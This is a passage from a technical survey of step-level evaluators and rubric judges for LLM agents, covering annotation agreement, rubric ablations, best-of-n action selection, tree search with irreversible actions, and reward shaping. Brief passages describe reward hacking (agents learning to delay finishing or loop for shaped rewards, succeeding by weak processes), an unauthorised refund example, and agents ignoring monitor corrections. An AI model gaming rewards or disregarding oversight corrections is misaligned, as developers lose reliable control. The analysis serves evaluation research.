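All these scores depend on the human labels being right. AgentProcessBench's annotators agreed on 89.1 percent of steps, which corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.767. Together, these figures imply that the annotators would agree on about 53 percent of steps by chance, mainly because both use +1 so often.

The annotators could see draft labels from three models as they worked. A group that relabelled 100 trajectories without the drafts matched 84.06 percent of the final labels. Fan and colleagues also note that the final labels match the three models' labels on only 66.9 to 72.1 percent of steps, so the annotators didn't copy them.

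The drafts may still have had a smaller effect, since the annotators' agreement with the models might have been even lower without them. If chance agreement is again 53 percent, the relabelling corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66, down from 0.767. This drop matters more because the new group was compared with labels that two people had already discussed and corrected. Those labels should contain fewer mistakes than one annotator's first attempt, so agreement with them should be higher. One could test the drafts' influence directly by checking whether the new group's labels match the drafts less often than the original labels do.

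DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the drafts, but Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored highest as an evaluator, so any influence from the drafts probably didn't decide which evaluator came first.

The relabelling suggests a practical limit on step accuracy. The best evaluator matched 81.6 percent of the human labels, and the new group of people who relabelled a small sample matched only slightly more. More capable models have appeared since these tests, and some may already agree with the labels as often as people do. For those models, a further gain in step accuracy could come from better judgement or from a closer fit to these annotators' habits, and the benchmark can't be used to tell which.

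## Testing whether the rubric changes the score

An evaluator can match human labels well without using its rubric, because it may already have learned what a good step usually looks like. The refund shop would notice this only after changing its policy. If it dropped the confirmation rule for small refunds, the evaluator would still lower its score for the unconfirmed 54-dollar refund. Benchmarks of human labels can't detect this problem because their labels apply only one standard to each step. Detecting it requires an experiment that changes the rubric but keeps the step the same.

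### Ways to change a rubric

| Change | What should happen to the score | What else could explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rubric | It becomes less accurate | The prompt is shorter and may ask for a different kind of answer |
| Replace it with a generic one | It misses requirements specific to the step | Generic criteria may be easier to apply |
| Swap in another step's rubric | It changes, usually downwards | A mismatched rubric may confuse the evaluator |
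| Reverse one criterion | It moves in a direction known in advance | Random variation |
| Reword it with the same meaning | It stays the same | Random variation |

Removing the rubric is the most common test and the hardest to interpret. If accuracy falls, the rubric was useful, but it may only have reminded the evaluator of a detail in the customer's message. Reversing the rubric's criteria is more informative because an evaluator that uses the rubric only as a reminder won't shift its score to match the reversed criteria.

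All these tests need a baseline from repeated runs, because a model can give different scores to the same prompt. In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score 1,600 summaries on a scale where 5 meant excellent, then on one where 1 meant excellent, with the criteria unchanged. When they reran the original prompt, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 86.2 percent of the time. When they reversed the scale and converted the scores to a common one, Gemma's two scores matched 80.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.4's matched 81.9 percent. Reversing the scale therefore lowered agreement by about 17 points for Gemma and about 4 for GPT-5.4, a difference that can't be seen from the reversed-scale figures alone.

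### Removing the checklist from Web-Shepherd's benchmark

Kim, Chae and colleagues tested three prompted models on WebRewardBench with and without a reference checklist, using either text alone or text and screenshots. The checklist raised the mean reciprocal rank in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the benchmark's four parts. The exception was Qwen2.5-VL-72B with text alone on WebArena.

However, adding the checklist also changed the form of the answer. Without it, the models rated each action from 1 to 5, and with it, they gave each checklist item one of three verdicts. Other results from the same paper suggest that this difference matters a great deal. The table shows GPT-4o's mean reciprocal rank when it read the page as text.

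| What GPT-4o was given | Mind2Web: new tasks | New websites | New domains | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist, three-way rating | 49.3 | 44.5 | 47.2 | 44.9 |
| No checklist, 1–5 rating | 56.9 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 59.2 |
| A checklist it wrote itself | 59.6 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 55.4 |
| The reference checklist | 67.4 | 70.3 | 70.2 | 69.7 |

Without a checklist, moving from a three-way to a five-point rating gained 8 to 14 points, about as much as the reference checklist then added. One likely reason is that a finer scale produces fewer ties. The average of five three-way ratings can take 11 values, and the average of five 1–5 ratings can take 21. The average of five sets of three-way verdicts on four checklist items can take 41. Some of the checklist's benefit could therefore come from finer scoring rather than from the content of its items.

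Finer scoring may not fully explain the gain from the reference checklists. GPT-4o's own checklists allowed equally fine scoring but beat the 1–5 rating in only one part of the benchmark, so the content of the reference checklists evidently mattered. If GPT-4o wrote the reference checklists with the expert's trajectory in view, as it did for the training data, they contain hints about the expert's route. Part of the gain would then come from this extra information, because the benchmark counts the expert's action as correct.

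Kim, Chae and colleagues also retrained the 3-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd without checklists and, separately, without written feedback. Its accuracy dropped substantially both times. This shows that checklists and feedback help an evaluator learn, but a trained evaluator might still rely on them very little when scoring.

A more direct test keeps the trained model fixed and changes only the checklist. When the 8-billion-parameter Web-Shepherd used checklists it had generated itself instead of the reference ones, the share of steps on which it ranked the expert's action first fell from 85.9 to 76.7 percent on Mind2Web's new domains. The checklist's text therefore does affect the ranking. On WebArena, the same change meant that the model ranked the expert's action first on one fewer step out of 69, while the smaller model did so on three more.

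### Removing the criteria from ARCO

Tian and colleagues trained three altered versions of ARCO, the method whose evaluator writes three criteria for each step. One version predicts scores without writing criteria. Another uses the same three criteria for every step in a dataset. The last writes criteria for each step but isn't given the history. The table gives the percentage of questions that each resulting policy answered correctly.

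| Questions, policy | Full ARCO | No criteria | Fixed criteria | No history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen | 42.8 | 39.8 | 38.0 | 41.6 |
| HotpotQA, Llama | 36.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 35.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen | 65.2 | 62.4 | 63.8 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA with Qwen, removing the criteria lowered the score by 3.0 points, or 15 of the 500 questions, and using fixed criteria lowered it by 4.8 points, or 24 questions. As with ARCO's leads over other methods, the precision of these differences depends on how many questions only one of the two policies answered correctly, which is unknown. A net loss of 15 reaches two standard errors only if there were at most 56 such questions, while a net loss of 24 allows up to 144. The loss from fixed criteria is therefore the more reliable result.

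Training runs also vary by chance. Nine HotpotQA runs with the Qwen policy used criteria written for each step and differed only in the number of criteria or the model behind the evaluator. Their scores ranged from 40.6 to 42.8. Both altered versions scored below that range, which suggests step-specific criteria helped in this setting. With Llama, the losses were only 1.2 and 1.4 points, although the paper's text gives the loss from removing criteria on HotpotQA as 3.0 to 3.5 points.

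*Rubric-Guided Process Reward for Stepwise Model Routing* (2026) reports a similar replacement test in mathematics, for a system that chooses which model handles each step of a solution. Accuracy fell when a fixed starting rubric replaced the learned one. It also fell when the system kept generated criteria without checking statistically that they predicted anything, which suggests that some were noisy or redundant.

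These experiments measure how well a policy performs after training, so they are only indirect evidence about the evaluator. In ARCO, removing the criteria also removes the part of the warm-up in which the evaluator learns to write criteria like GPT-5.4's. That training could improve the evaluator's internal representation of a step even if its scores did not depend on the text of the criteria. One could separate the two effects by giving the trained evaluator criteria written for a different step and checking whether its score changes. Tian and colleagues do not report such a test.

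### Criteria written after the action

ARCO's evaluator sees the action before it writes the criteria. With $x$ for the task, $h_t$ for the history and $a_t$ for the action, it first produces criteria $R_t$ and then a score:

$$R_t = \rho(x, h_t, a_t), \qquad s_t = g(x, h_t, a_t, R_t).$$

Apart from random variation in sampling, $R_t$ contains no information that isn't already in the other inputs. A scorer that ignored the criteria could in principle fit the outcomes just as well, so the training loss doesn't force the score to depend on them. Writing criteria may still help the model, as reasoning before an answer often does. But a reader can't assume that the criteria caused the score, because the model may have written them to fit a score it would have given anyway.

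Late criteria can also be lenient. For the unauthorised refund, the evaluator could write "the money goes to the card used for the purchase", which the step satisfies, or "the customer has agreed", which it doesn't. Both are sensible criteria, and nothing outside the evaluator determines which one it picks.

The way ARCO computes its scores weakens the link further. It doesn't check the criteria one at a time, but takes all three scores from the average of the model's internal vectors for the $N$ tokens it reads:

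$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{N}\Big(\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{task, history, action}} v_i \; + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{criteria}} v_j\Big).$$

The model reads from left to right and the criteria come last, so changing them can't affect what the earlier tokens contribute to the average. If the task, history and action take up 450 tokens and the criteria 50, nine tenths of the average stays the same when the criteria change. The remaining tenth could still affect the score a lot, because the scoring layer can give extra weight to features that appear only there. During the warm-up, the second number was trained to match GPT-5.4's score for the second criterion. After that, the loss depends only on the mean of the three numbers, so the second number may no longer be a score for the second criterion. An easy check would be to reorder the criteria and see whether the numbers move with them.

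Training an evaluator on many rubrics that call for different scores should make it rely more on the rubric it is given. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to rank answers under any written principle, such as a preference for plain language without jargon. They wrote 200 principles and used 50 in a benchmark. The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of the principle, because ten models wrote new answers for each pairing of a prompt and a principle, so the same answers are never ranked under opposing principles. A reward model could therefore get some rankings right just by recognising which answers came from stronger models.

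### Matching criteria to actions

Tian and colleagues tested whether ARCO's criteria are about the step they accompany. They gave GPT-4o-mini one step's criteria and four actions from the same trajectory, without the question or the history, and asked it to pick the action the criteria were written for. It was right 42 to 55 percent of the time, depending on the dataset and policy, compared with 25 percent by chance, so the criteria are at least partly specific to their steps.

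This doesn't show that the criteria affect the score. The evaluator had already seen the action, so it could write recognisable criteria and then ignore them when scoring. The sample is also probably unusual. The test needs four different actions, and an agent on HotpotQA can make at most three searches before it answers, so only attempts that used all three searches would qualify.

The test can penalise a good criterion. In one failure that Tian and colleagues describe, the agent had run out of searches and submitted "November 2004". The criteria discouraged unsupported guesses, so GPT-4o-mini chose another search as the better match. Criteria that describe what the agent did are easier to match to its action than criteria that describe what it should have done, which may point to a different action.

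Writing more criteria added little. Tian and colleagues varied the number of criteria per step on HotpotQA and grouped them by meaning. Nine criteria still covered only about three themes, and in one extreme case all seven criteria for a step were identical. The policy's accuracy showed no trend, at 41.0 percent with one criterion, 42.8 with three, 41.4 with five, 40.6 with seven and 42.4 with nine.

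Criteria on the same theme also received somewhat different scores. Tian and colleagues interpret the repetition as a way of giving important themes more weight. It does so in the average, but that doesn't explain why two paraphrases score differently. The model computes all the scores from one pooled vector, which could explain the difference because nothing requires similar criteria to receive similar scores.

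### Reversing the standard

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 medical conversations with answers from each of two models and had Mistral-7B write criteria with the opposite meaning, leaving the answers unchanged. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict in only 16.8 percent of cases for one model's answers and 32.2 percent for the other's.

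Those figures may make the judge look less responsive than it is. In most of the remaining cases, it marked the answer as meeting neither criterion, which can be correct. An answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". But the experiment had no baseline from repeated runs and counted a change in either direction as a success, so some of the changes may have been random. The judge was also weak in general. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced a satisfactory answer with an unsatisfactory one, its verdicts changed correctly in only 37.7 percent of pairs. The result is stronger evidence that small judges can be unreliable than that judges in general ignore rubrics.

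Evidence from agents is more encouraging. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked judges whether an agent's whole trajectory was safe under a strict written policy, then replaced the policy with a lenient one covering the same risks. Between 32 and 71 percent of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe, so the judges were clearly responding to the policy's content.

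Weng and colleagues also reworded the policy in ways that three annotators certified as equivalent. Moving the exceptions to the front changed up to 9.1 percent of verdicts beyond the variation between identical runs. For every judge, switching to a lenient policy had at least three times the effect of any equivalent rewording. For GPT-5.6-sol, the most capable judge they tested, the switch changed 59 percent of verdicts, while equivalent rewording changed no more than repeating the same run did. These results don't support their conclusion that judges respond to real and cosmetic changes with comparable strength.

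A judge can shift its verdicts in the right direction when the rubric changes but still change too many of them. Weng and colleagues chose their main sample so that human labels differed between strict and lenient standards on half the items. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed 141 of its 200 verdicts in the policy switch. If those 200 items had the same split, at least 41 of the changes were on trajectories that people had labelled the same way under both standards.

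None of these studies swaps or reverses criteria for an agent's individual steps, and Weng and colleagues say their protocol doesn't measure step-level judging. A step evaluator may respond differently, especially if training has taught it one standard. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) finds that a judge's verdict on one criterion can change depending on the other criteria in the prompt, even when the response is the same. A reversal test on steps should therefore change one criterion and track the verdicts on all of them.

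### When the rubric is wrong

An evaluator that follows its rubric also follows any mistakes in it. Web-Shepherd writes its checklist before it has observed how the site works. Kim, Chae and colleagues list invented checklist items among the three most frequent sources of error in their search runs. One checklist relied on a results filter that the site didn't have, and another sent the agent to a customer reviews section that didn't exist.

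An impossible rubric item doesn't change the ranking if every candidate action fails it equally, but it can if one action seems to make progress on it. Under Web-Shepherd's scoring rule, confidently labeling one of four items "In Progress" adds 0.125 to the score. An agent that searches for a filter that doesn't exist can therefore score as high as one that makes the same partial progress on a real subgoal.

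Rubrics can also require too much or too little. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compares handwritten and generated checks while keeping the judges and outputs fixed, and attributes the judges' strictness to requirements irrelevant to the task. *PReMISE* (2026) gives the example of a rubric that requires only a "helpful, factual, and clear" answer. A judge using it might give a high score to a fluent message that promises a 60-day return window when the store allows 30. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o was less accurate at comparing answers with naively generated rubrics (42.9 percent) than with no rubric (55.6 percent).

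Kim, Chae and colleagues gave evaluators checklists of varying quality and found that better checklists led to more accurate rankings, but only as far as the model's own ability allowed. On a five-point scale, GPT-4o's checklists scored 4.16 for quality and those of the larger Web-Shepherd model scored 3.91, although GPT-4o was also the judge and may have favoured its own style. Yet when each model used its own checklists on Mind2Web's new domains, GPT-4o ranked the expert's action first on 36.9 percent of steps and Web-Shepherd did so on 76.7 percent. Even with the reference checklists, GPT-4o reached only 51.3 percent.

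## Experiments that use the evaluator to choose actions

Researchers can also test an evaluator by letting it choose an agent's actions and counting how many tasks the agent completes. The method is best-of-n applied to single actions. At each step, the evaluator scores several candidate actions before any of them runs, and the agent carries out only the one with the highest score.

Scores can also guide tree search with backtracking, in which the agent tries an action, looks at the result, and can return to an earlier state if another branch looks better. Another method is selection among finished trajectories, in which the agent attempts the whole task several times and a judge picks one attempt. Irreversible actions rule out selection among finished trajectories in a live environment, because every attempt takes effect. Kim, Chae and colleagues give the example of an agent that makes eight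 attempts to book a nonrefundable plane ticket. Tree search can explore freely before an irreversible action but can't undo one. Choosing one action at a time never requires undoing anything, although the evaluator may still pick the wrong irreversible action.

### Five candidates per step on WebArena-lite

Kim, Chae and colleagues tested Web-Shepherd on WebArena-lite, a set of 165 tasks on five simulated websites. At each step the policy samples 20 outputs, and the five most frequent distinct actions become the candidates. If two candidates get the same score, the agent takes the one it sampled more often. The task counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

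| Policy | Evaluator | Success (%) | Tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 23.64 | 39 | |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.75 | 26 | −13 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, checklist | 24.24 | 40 | +1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 32.12 | 53 | +14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 34.55 | 57 | +18 |
| GPT-4o | None | 31.52 | 52 | |
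| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini, checklist | 26.67 | 44 | −8 |
| GPT-4o | Web-Shepherd, 3 billion parameters | 36.97 | 61 | +9 |
| GPT-4o | Web-Shepherd, 8 billion parameters | 39.39 | 65 | +13 |

With the larger Web-Shepherd model, the GPT-4o-mini policy outperformed GPT-4o working alone. Its gain over GPT-4o-mini working alone was 10.9 points, with a standard error of about 5.0 points if the two runs are treated as independent. The gain is therefore probably real, but it could be anywhere from about 1 to 21 points. The other changes are less certain. The untrained judge lowered the GPT-4o-mini policy's score by 1.8 standard errors and the GPT-4o policy's score by only about one, a drop that could easily be chance.

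The run without an evaluator also seems to have taken a single sample at each step, so part of the gain could come from drawing 20 samples and discarding rare actions. Comparing two evaluators avoids this problem. Web-Shepherd led the GPT-4o-mini judge with a checklist by 17 tasks, or 10.3 points, again with a standard error of about 5.0. (The paper's abstract gives 10.9 points as this lead, but that is the lead over using no evaluator.)

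The gain was also uneven across the five sites. Two of them, a store management system and a map, accounted for 13 of the 18 extra tasks solved. With the GPT-4o policy, the same evaluator lowered successes on GitLab, a site for software projects, from 18 to 15 out of 32.

### How a weak evaluator can do worse than none

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores favours actions that the evaluator has overrated. Suppose the refund agent has found the bottle and samples 20 actions. Sixteen ask the customer to confirm, which is correct, and the other four are each a different mistake, such as refunding the pet bed. Without an evaluator, the agent would act correctly 80 percent of the time. But the list of candidates contains each distinct action only once, so how often the agent sampled an action matters only when scores tie.

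Let asking deserve a score of 0.70 and always receive it. Each mistake deserves 0.40, but the evaluator gives it 0.36 nine times out of ten and 0.76 the tenth time. These errors average zero, and in a comparison of two candidates the evaluator prefers asking to a given mistake 90 percent of the time. Asking wins overall only if none of the four mistakes gets the flattering score. If the errors are independent, the probability of that is

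$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66.$$

The evaluator has therefore lowered the agent's accuracy from 80 to 66 percent. To break even, it would have to be right in 94.6 percent of comparisons. Adding more mistakes to the list of candidates lowers accuracy further, because the evaluator might score any of them too high. With nine mistakes, it would choose asking only 39 percent of the time. The chosen actions' scores are also too high. With four mistakes, the chosen action scores 0.72 on average but should score only 0.60, even though the evaluator's errors average zero over all candidates.

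The same evaluator would help a less capable policy. If only eight of the 20 samples asked for confirmation, the evaluator would raise the agent's accuracy from 40 to 66 percent. This difference may explain why the GPT-4o-mini judge with a checklist made little difference to the GPT-4o-mini policy but seemed to harm GPT-4o, although the sampling error is too large to be sure.

Systematic errors can do more damage than random ones. If every candidate's score had the same amount of random error, the judge would at worst pick at random. But a judge that consistently scores a certain kind of mistake highest will choose it whenever it appears. GPT-4o-mini without a checklist may be such a judge, since it ranked the expert's action first less often than chance on WebRewardBench.

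### Scrolling and repeated actions

Kim, Chae and colleagues identified three frequent sources of error in their search runs. Two were the invented checklist items described earlier and a failure to anticipate what an action would reveal. In one case, the agent needed to scroll down to find a save button, but it clicked on something else because the evaluator had scored the scroll too low.

The checklist probably contributes to this problem. Its items are coarse subgoals, and scrolling rarely completes one. The evaluator must also score the scroll before the new part of the page appears, so it can give credit only for what it predicts will be there. A wrong click that seems to make partial progress on one item can therefore score higher than the scroll.

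The third source was misreading the page. The evaluator sometimes overlooked the effect of an earlier action, and the agent then repeated that action unnecessarily. Web-Shepherd's scoring rule does little to prevent this, because a redundant click keeps all the credit for past work and is outscored only by a candidate that seems to make further progress. If the repeated click leaves the page unchanged, the policy may well propose similar candidates at the next step, and the agent can get stuck.

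### Searching with backtracking

Tree search could correct for an undervalued scroll, because the agent can go back and try scrolling after another action fails. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) uses tree search for web agents. It scores actions with Web-Shepherd's checklist formula, but uses a prompted GPT-4o instead of a trained evaluator. GPT-4o also proposes up to three actions at each step. Untried actions stay in a queue, and the agent can return to the page where it first proposed one of them.

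To go back, the system opens a second browser tab, loads the nearest page it can reach by URL, and replays the remaining actions. It compares each page with a stored copy and abandons the attempt if they don't match. Some actions make going back unsafe, so before each click the system uses simple rules to guess whether the click will permanently change something. The rules treat most buttons as risky and links as safe. After the click, the system checks whether the browser sent a type of request that usually changes data on the server. If so, it discards all earlier states and restarts the search from the current page. The second check classified only about 37 percent of the actions flagged in advance as destructive.

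On the refund desk, this agent could freely open both orders and go back. It would put off pressing the refund button while it still had safe actions to try, which might give it time to ask the customer. But these rules don't require the customer's agreement.

WebOperator completed 54.6 percent of the 812 tasks in WebArena, compared with 37.2 percent for WebPilot, the best earlier tree search agent in the comparison. This doesn't show that WebOperator scores actions better, because Dihan and colleagues took the other agents' results from their original papers, which counted search steps differently, and WebOperator also gives its agent examples from past runs. Their experiment on 155 WebArena-lite tasks is more informative because they added one part of the system at a time.

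| Parts added so far | Success (%) | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step | 47.74 | 74 |
| Only action types that the page allows | 49.03 | 76 |
| Rules that reject invalid actions | 53.55 | 83 |
| Several candidates per step | 52.90 | 82 |
| Merged duplicates and varied prompts | 54.84 | 85 |
| Basic tree search | 51.61 | 80 |
| Handling of destructive actions, faster backtracking | 51.61 | 80 |
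| Choice that depends on the type of action | 58.71 | 91 |
| Backtracking rehearsed in a second tab | 60.00 | 93 |

Generating several candidates did no better than generating a single valid action, and basic tree search reduced the number of completed tasks by five. The largest improvement came from rules that favour safe actions and delay actions that are destructive or end the task. Differences between neighbouring rows are all within about 1.3 standard errors, so the order of importance is uncertain. The full system completed 19 more tasks than the simplest agent, a difference of about 2.2 standard errors.

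WebOperator merges equivalent candidate actions and adds their scores, so two versions of an action that each score 0.4 beat a different action that scores 0.5. Adding the scores restores some of the policy's own preference, which is lost when each distinct action is listed only once. But it also means an action can win because the policy proposed it often, even if the evaluator rated it lower.

### Trained evaluators for coding agents

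Researchers have also trained evaluators to guide coding agents. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) uses a small model that predicts a numerical score for each action. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses a rubric. For each bug report, one model writes criteria, such as which functions the fix should change, and the evaluator scores the agent's work against them. Han and colleagues train the evaluator to rank finished trajectories. To compare actions partway through a task, they add each candidate to the history so far and have the evaluator score the result.

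The method was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Guidance raised the success rate of a 30-billion-parameter policy from 63.5 to 71.2 percent. Running several complete attempts in parallel and selecting from them gave 69.9 percent. The 1.3-point difference is well within sampling error, but guidance took 36.5 minutes per issue instead of 63.8 and used about a third as many actions.

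The 4-billion-parameter policy improved only from 38.9 to 40.7 percent. In the refund calculation, a less capable policy had more to gain, but that calculation assumed that the candidates always included a good action. A small model may often generate no good action, in which case even a perfect evaluator can't choose one.

Han and colleagues list the test suite among the inputs to the model that writes the rubric. They say this model doesn't know the answer, but they don't specify which tests it receives. If these include the tests that decide whether a fix succeeds, the rubric could hint at the correct fix and inflate the results.

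### Choosing among eight finished attempts

An agent that answers research questions mostly reads, so it can usually attempt the same question several times without harm. Fan and colleagues used prompted judges to choose among eight attempts at each of a set of GAIA questions, and compared four rules for choosing. The outcome rule selects the first attempt that the judge predicts is successful. One step rule selects the attempt with the most steps labelled +1, and the other selects the attempt with the highest share of such steps. The two-stage rule narrows the attempts using the outcome verdict, then chooses among those left using the step labels. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

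| Judge | Outcome | Two-stage | Highest share | Most good steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6 | 64.2 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6 | 58.5 | 54.7 | 49.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 35.9 | 50.9 | 49.1 | 45.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 45.3 | 37.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 37.7 | 43.4 | 47.2 | 41.5 |

At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 77.4 percent of questions, the highest score any selection rule could reach. The two-stage rule beat the outcome rule with every judge, so the step labels helped. But taking the most common answer, which requires no judge, was correct for 49.1 percent of questions, and the two-stage rule beat that with only three of the five judges.

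All the percentages match whole numbers of questions out of 53. If the test had 53 questions, each figure has a standard error of almost 7 percentage points, and the two-stage rule's lead over the outcome rule ranges from one question to eight. Ranking attempts by their share of good steps worked better than ranking them by their number of good steps with all five judges, probably because counting favours long attempts. By count, an attempt with nine good steps out of 15 would beat one with six out of six.

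Fan and colleagues also removed the error-propagation rule, so that the judges assessed each step independently. The best two-stage result, from DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking, fell from 64.2 to 50.9 percent. Gemini's result fell by 5.7 points, while the result from DeepSeek-V3.2 without thinking rose by 3.7. With propagation, an uncorrected error lowers the share of good steps further, so that share is more informative about the outcome. An evaluator that judges each step independently could therefore be worse at choosing among finished attempts, even if it judges single steps more accurately.

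### Feedback during a run

An agent can also revise its action using written feedback from the evaluator. Kim, Chae and colleagues had the agent revise an action whenever it scored lower than the previous one, up to twice, and kept the highest-scoring version. With the larger Web-Shepherd model as evaluator, the GPT-4o-mini agent completed 46 tasks, compared with 39 without feedback and 57 when the evaluator chose among five candidate actions. The seven-task gain from feedback is less than one standard error.

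SWE-PRM (Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues, 2025) is an early example of giving coding agents feedback during a run. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a process reward model based on a list of common inefficiencies, such as redundant exploration, loops and failure to stop. Nanda, Khan and colleagues built a related system for engineers at Meta, in which a prompted model reads the trajectory every few steps and looks for ignored instructions, unrequested changes, loops and repeated tool failures. If it finds one, it adds a correction to the agent's conversation. It runs in parallel so that the agent doesn't have to wait.

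According to a language model judge, agents recovered in 90.9 percent of conversations with a single correction. This figure overstates the benefit because some agents would have recovered anyway, as Nanda and colleagues saw when a correction arrived late. In a better test, they ran the detector on two groups of trajectories but sent corrections to only one. The detector found problems in 18.6 percent of its checks in the group without corrections and 15.1 percent in the group with them.

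Another experiment split live traffic in half for 15 days, with the system on for one half. In that half, 5.07 percent of tool calls failed, compared with 5.29 percent in the other. Engineers also stepped in 4.2 percent less often per session, and agents used 5.3 percent fewer tokens. These effects are small but statistically significant. None of these metrics measures whether the finished code was correct.

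In a sample of trajectories where the agent didn't recover, the most common reason was that it ignored the correction (37 percent). This can't happen when the evaluator selects the action.

### Success rates and the accuracy of single scores

A higher success rate shows that the evaluator improved some of the agent's choices, but not how many. The 18 extra tasks completed with Web-Shepherd could each result from a single corrected choice. Its ranking at the other steps might have been poor without affecting the outcome, because several candidates were acceptable or the agent could recover.

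The mistakes the evaluator corrected may also have been easy to catch. In the WebOperator experiment, simple rules that reject invalid actions added seven successful tasks without an evaluator. Web-Shepherd was trained on rejected actions that probably included many invalid ones, so part of its gain could come from avoiding invalid actions. Applying such rules to the candidates in every run, with and without the evaluator, would show how much of the gain remains once invalid actions are removed.

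Success in choosing actions is also weak evidence that the scores' absolute values are meaningful, since only their order affects the choice. Kim, Chae and colleagues therefore compared scores with outcomes directly. They subtracted the average of a trajectory's earlier scores from its final score and found that larger differences went with higher success rates for Web-Shepherd, but not clearly for GPT-4o-mini. In a sample of 30 successes and 30 failures, Web-Shepherd's scores rose steadily in the successes and stayed fairly flat in the failures. So its scores follow progress through a task, but a checklist score should rise as the agent completes items even if the evaluator is poor at comparing two actions at the same step.

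Finally, an agent can succeed by bad methods. *AgentLens* (2026) classifies 10.7 percent of successful coding runs as reaching a correct fix through a weak process; the share ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 percent across eight models. An evaluator that steered an agent into such runs would get full credit for them if it were measured by success rate. An evaluator that enforces the refund desk's confirmation rule could lower that rate, as the earlier calculation showed. A more direct test would collect the steps where the evaluator overruled the policy's most frequent action and have people judge both actions against the rubric. Kim, Chae and colleagues' case studies describe a few bad choices of this kind, but not how often the evaluator's choice was better.

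## Experiments that use step scores as training rewards

An evaluator that chooses an agent's actions has to run whenever the agent does. If a developer instead trains the agent on the evaluator's scores, the developer can switch the evaluator off after training. The agent keeps what it learned, including anything it learned from the evaluator's mistakes. The developer has to turn the scores into rewards for training, and this conversion can affect the agent's behaviour as much as the scores themselves.

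### Rewarding progress without rewarding delay

A checklist score such as Web-Shepherd's measures total progress so far, not the progress made in the latest step. Suppose a refund checklist has four items and the agent completes one at each step. Its scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which add up to 2.5. If the agent instead reopens an order twice after completing the third item, its scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, which add up to 4.0. Training on the sum would teach the agent to put off finishing. Averaging the scores doesn't fix this, because the average also rises, from 0.63 to 0.67.

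The problem disappears if the reward for each step is the change in the score. The direct route then receives 0.25 four times, and the slow route receives the same plus 0 for each of its two wasted steps, so both total 1.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards like these leave the best policy for a task unchanged. Their method, potential-based shaping, gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

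$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra reward is simply the change in potential. Over an attempt with $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

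The potentials between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The sum depends only on the first and last potentials, whatever route the agent takes from start to end.

A language-model agent can easily break the conditions for this result. The potential must depend only on the state, and the state must include the whole history, because the current page doesn't show which items the agent has completed. The potentials cancel only if each step subtracts the same number that the previous step added, so they don't cancel if the evaluator rescores the same history and gives it a different score. Every attempt must end with the same potential, normally zero.

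The checklist example breaks the last condition, because an agent that completes every item ends at 1 and one that gives up halfway ends at 0.5. Rewarding the changes therefore adds the final checklist score to the task's own reward, which can change which policy is best. To meet the condition, the last step's reward would have to subtract all the credit earned so far. The extra rewards would then add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$ in every attempt at the task. In group-relative training on attempt totals, subtracting the group's average would cancel them. They could help only if the agent received credit for each step separately.

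Because of this guarantee, potential-based shaping can help an agent find the best policy sooner but can't change which policy is best. Under the τ-bench outcome reward, the refund agent has no reason to ask the customer to confirm, and shaping can't give it one, however good the rubric. A developer who wants the rubric to change the agent's behaviour has to use a different kind of reward. Ng and colleagues prove that any other extra reward can make a worse policy optimal unless the developer knows more about the task. They trace some well-known failures to such rewards, including a program that was rewarded for cycling towards a goal and learned to ride in loops, because it collected the reward on each approach and lost nothing when it turned away.

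Choudhury tested a related idea on the household text game ALFWorld, using a reference policy that succeeded on 65 percent of tasks. The evaluator's training targets were an equal mix of the usual estimates and the reference policy's advantage, which measures how much a step changes that policy's expected success. With 10,000 attempts to learn from and no shaping, the agent's success rate fell from 64 to 32 percent before recovering. With shaping, it rose steadily to 82 percent, but that run also drew on another 70,000 attempts by the reference policy. The guarantee doesn't cover this method either, because the advantage replaces half of the original target instead of being added to it.

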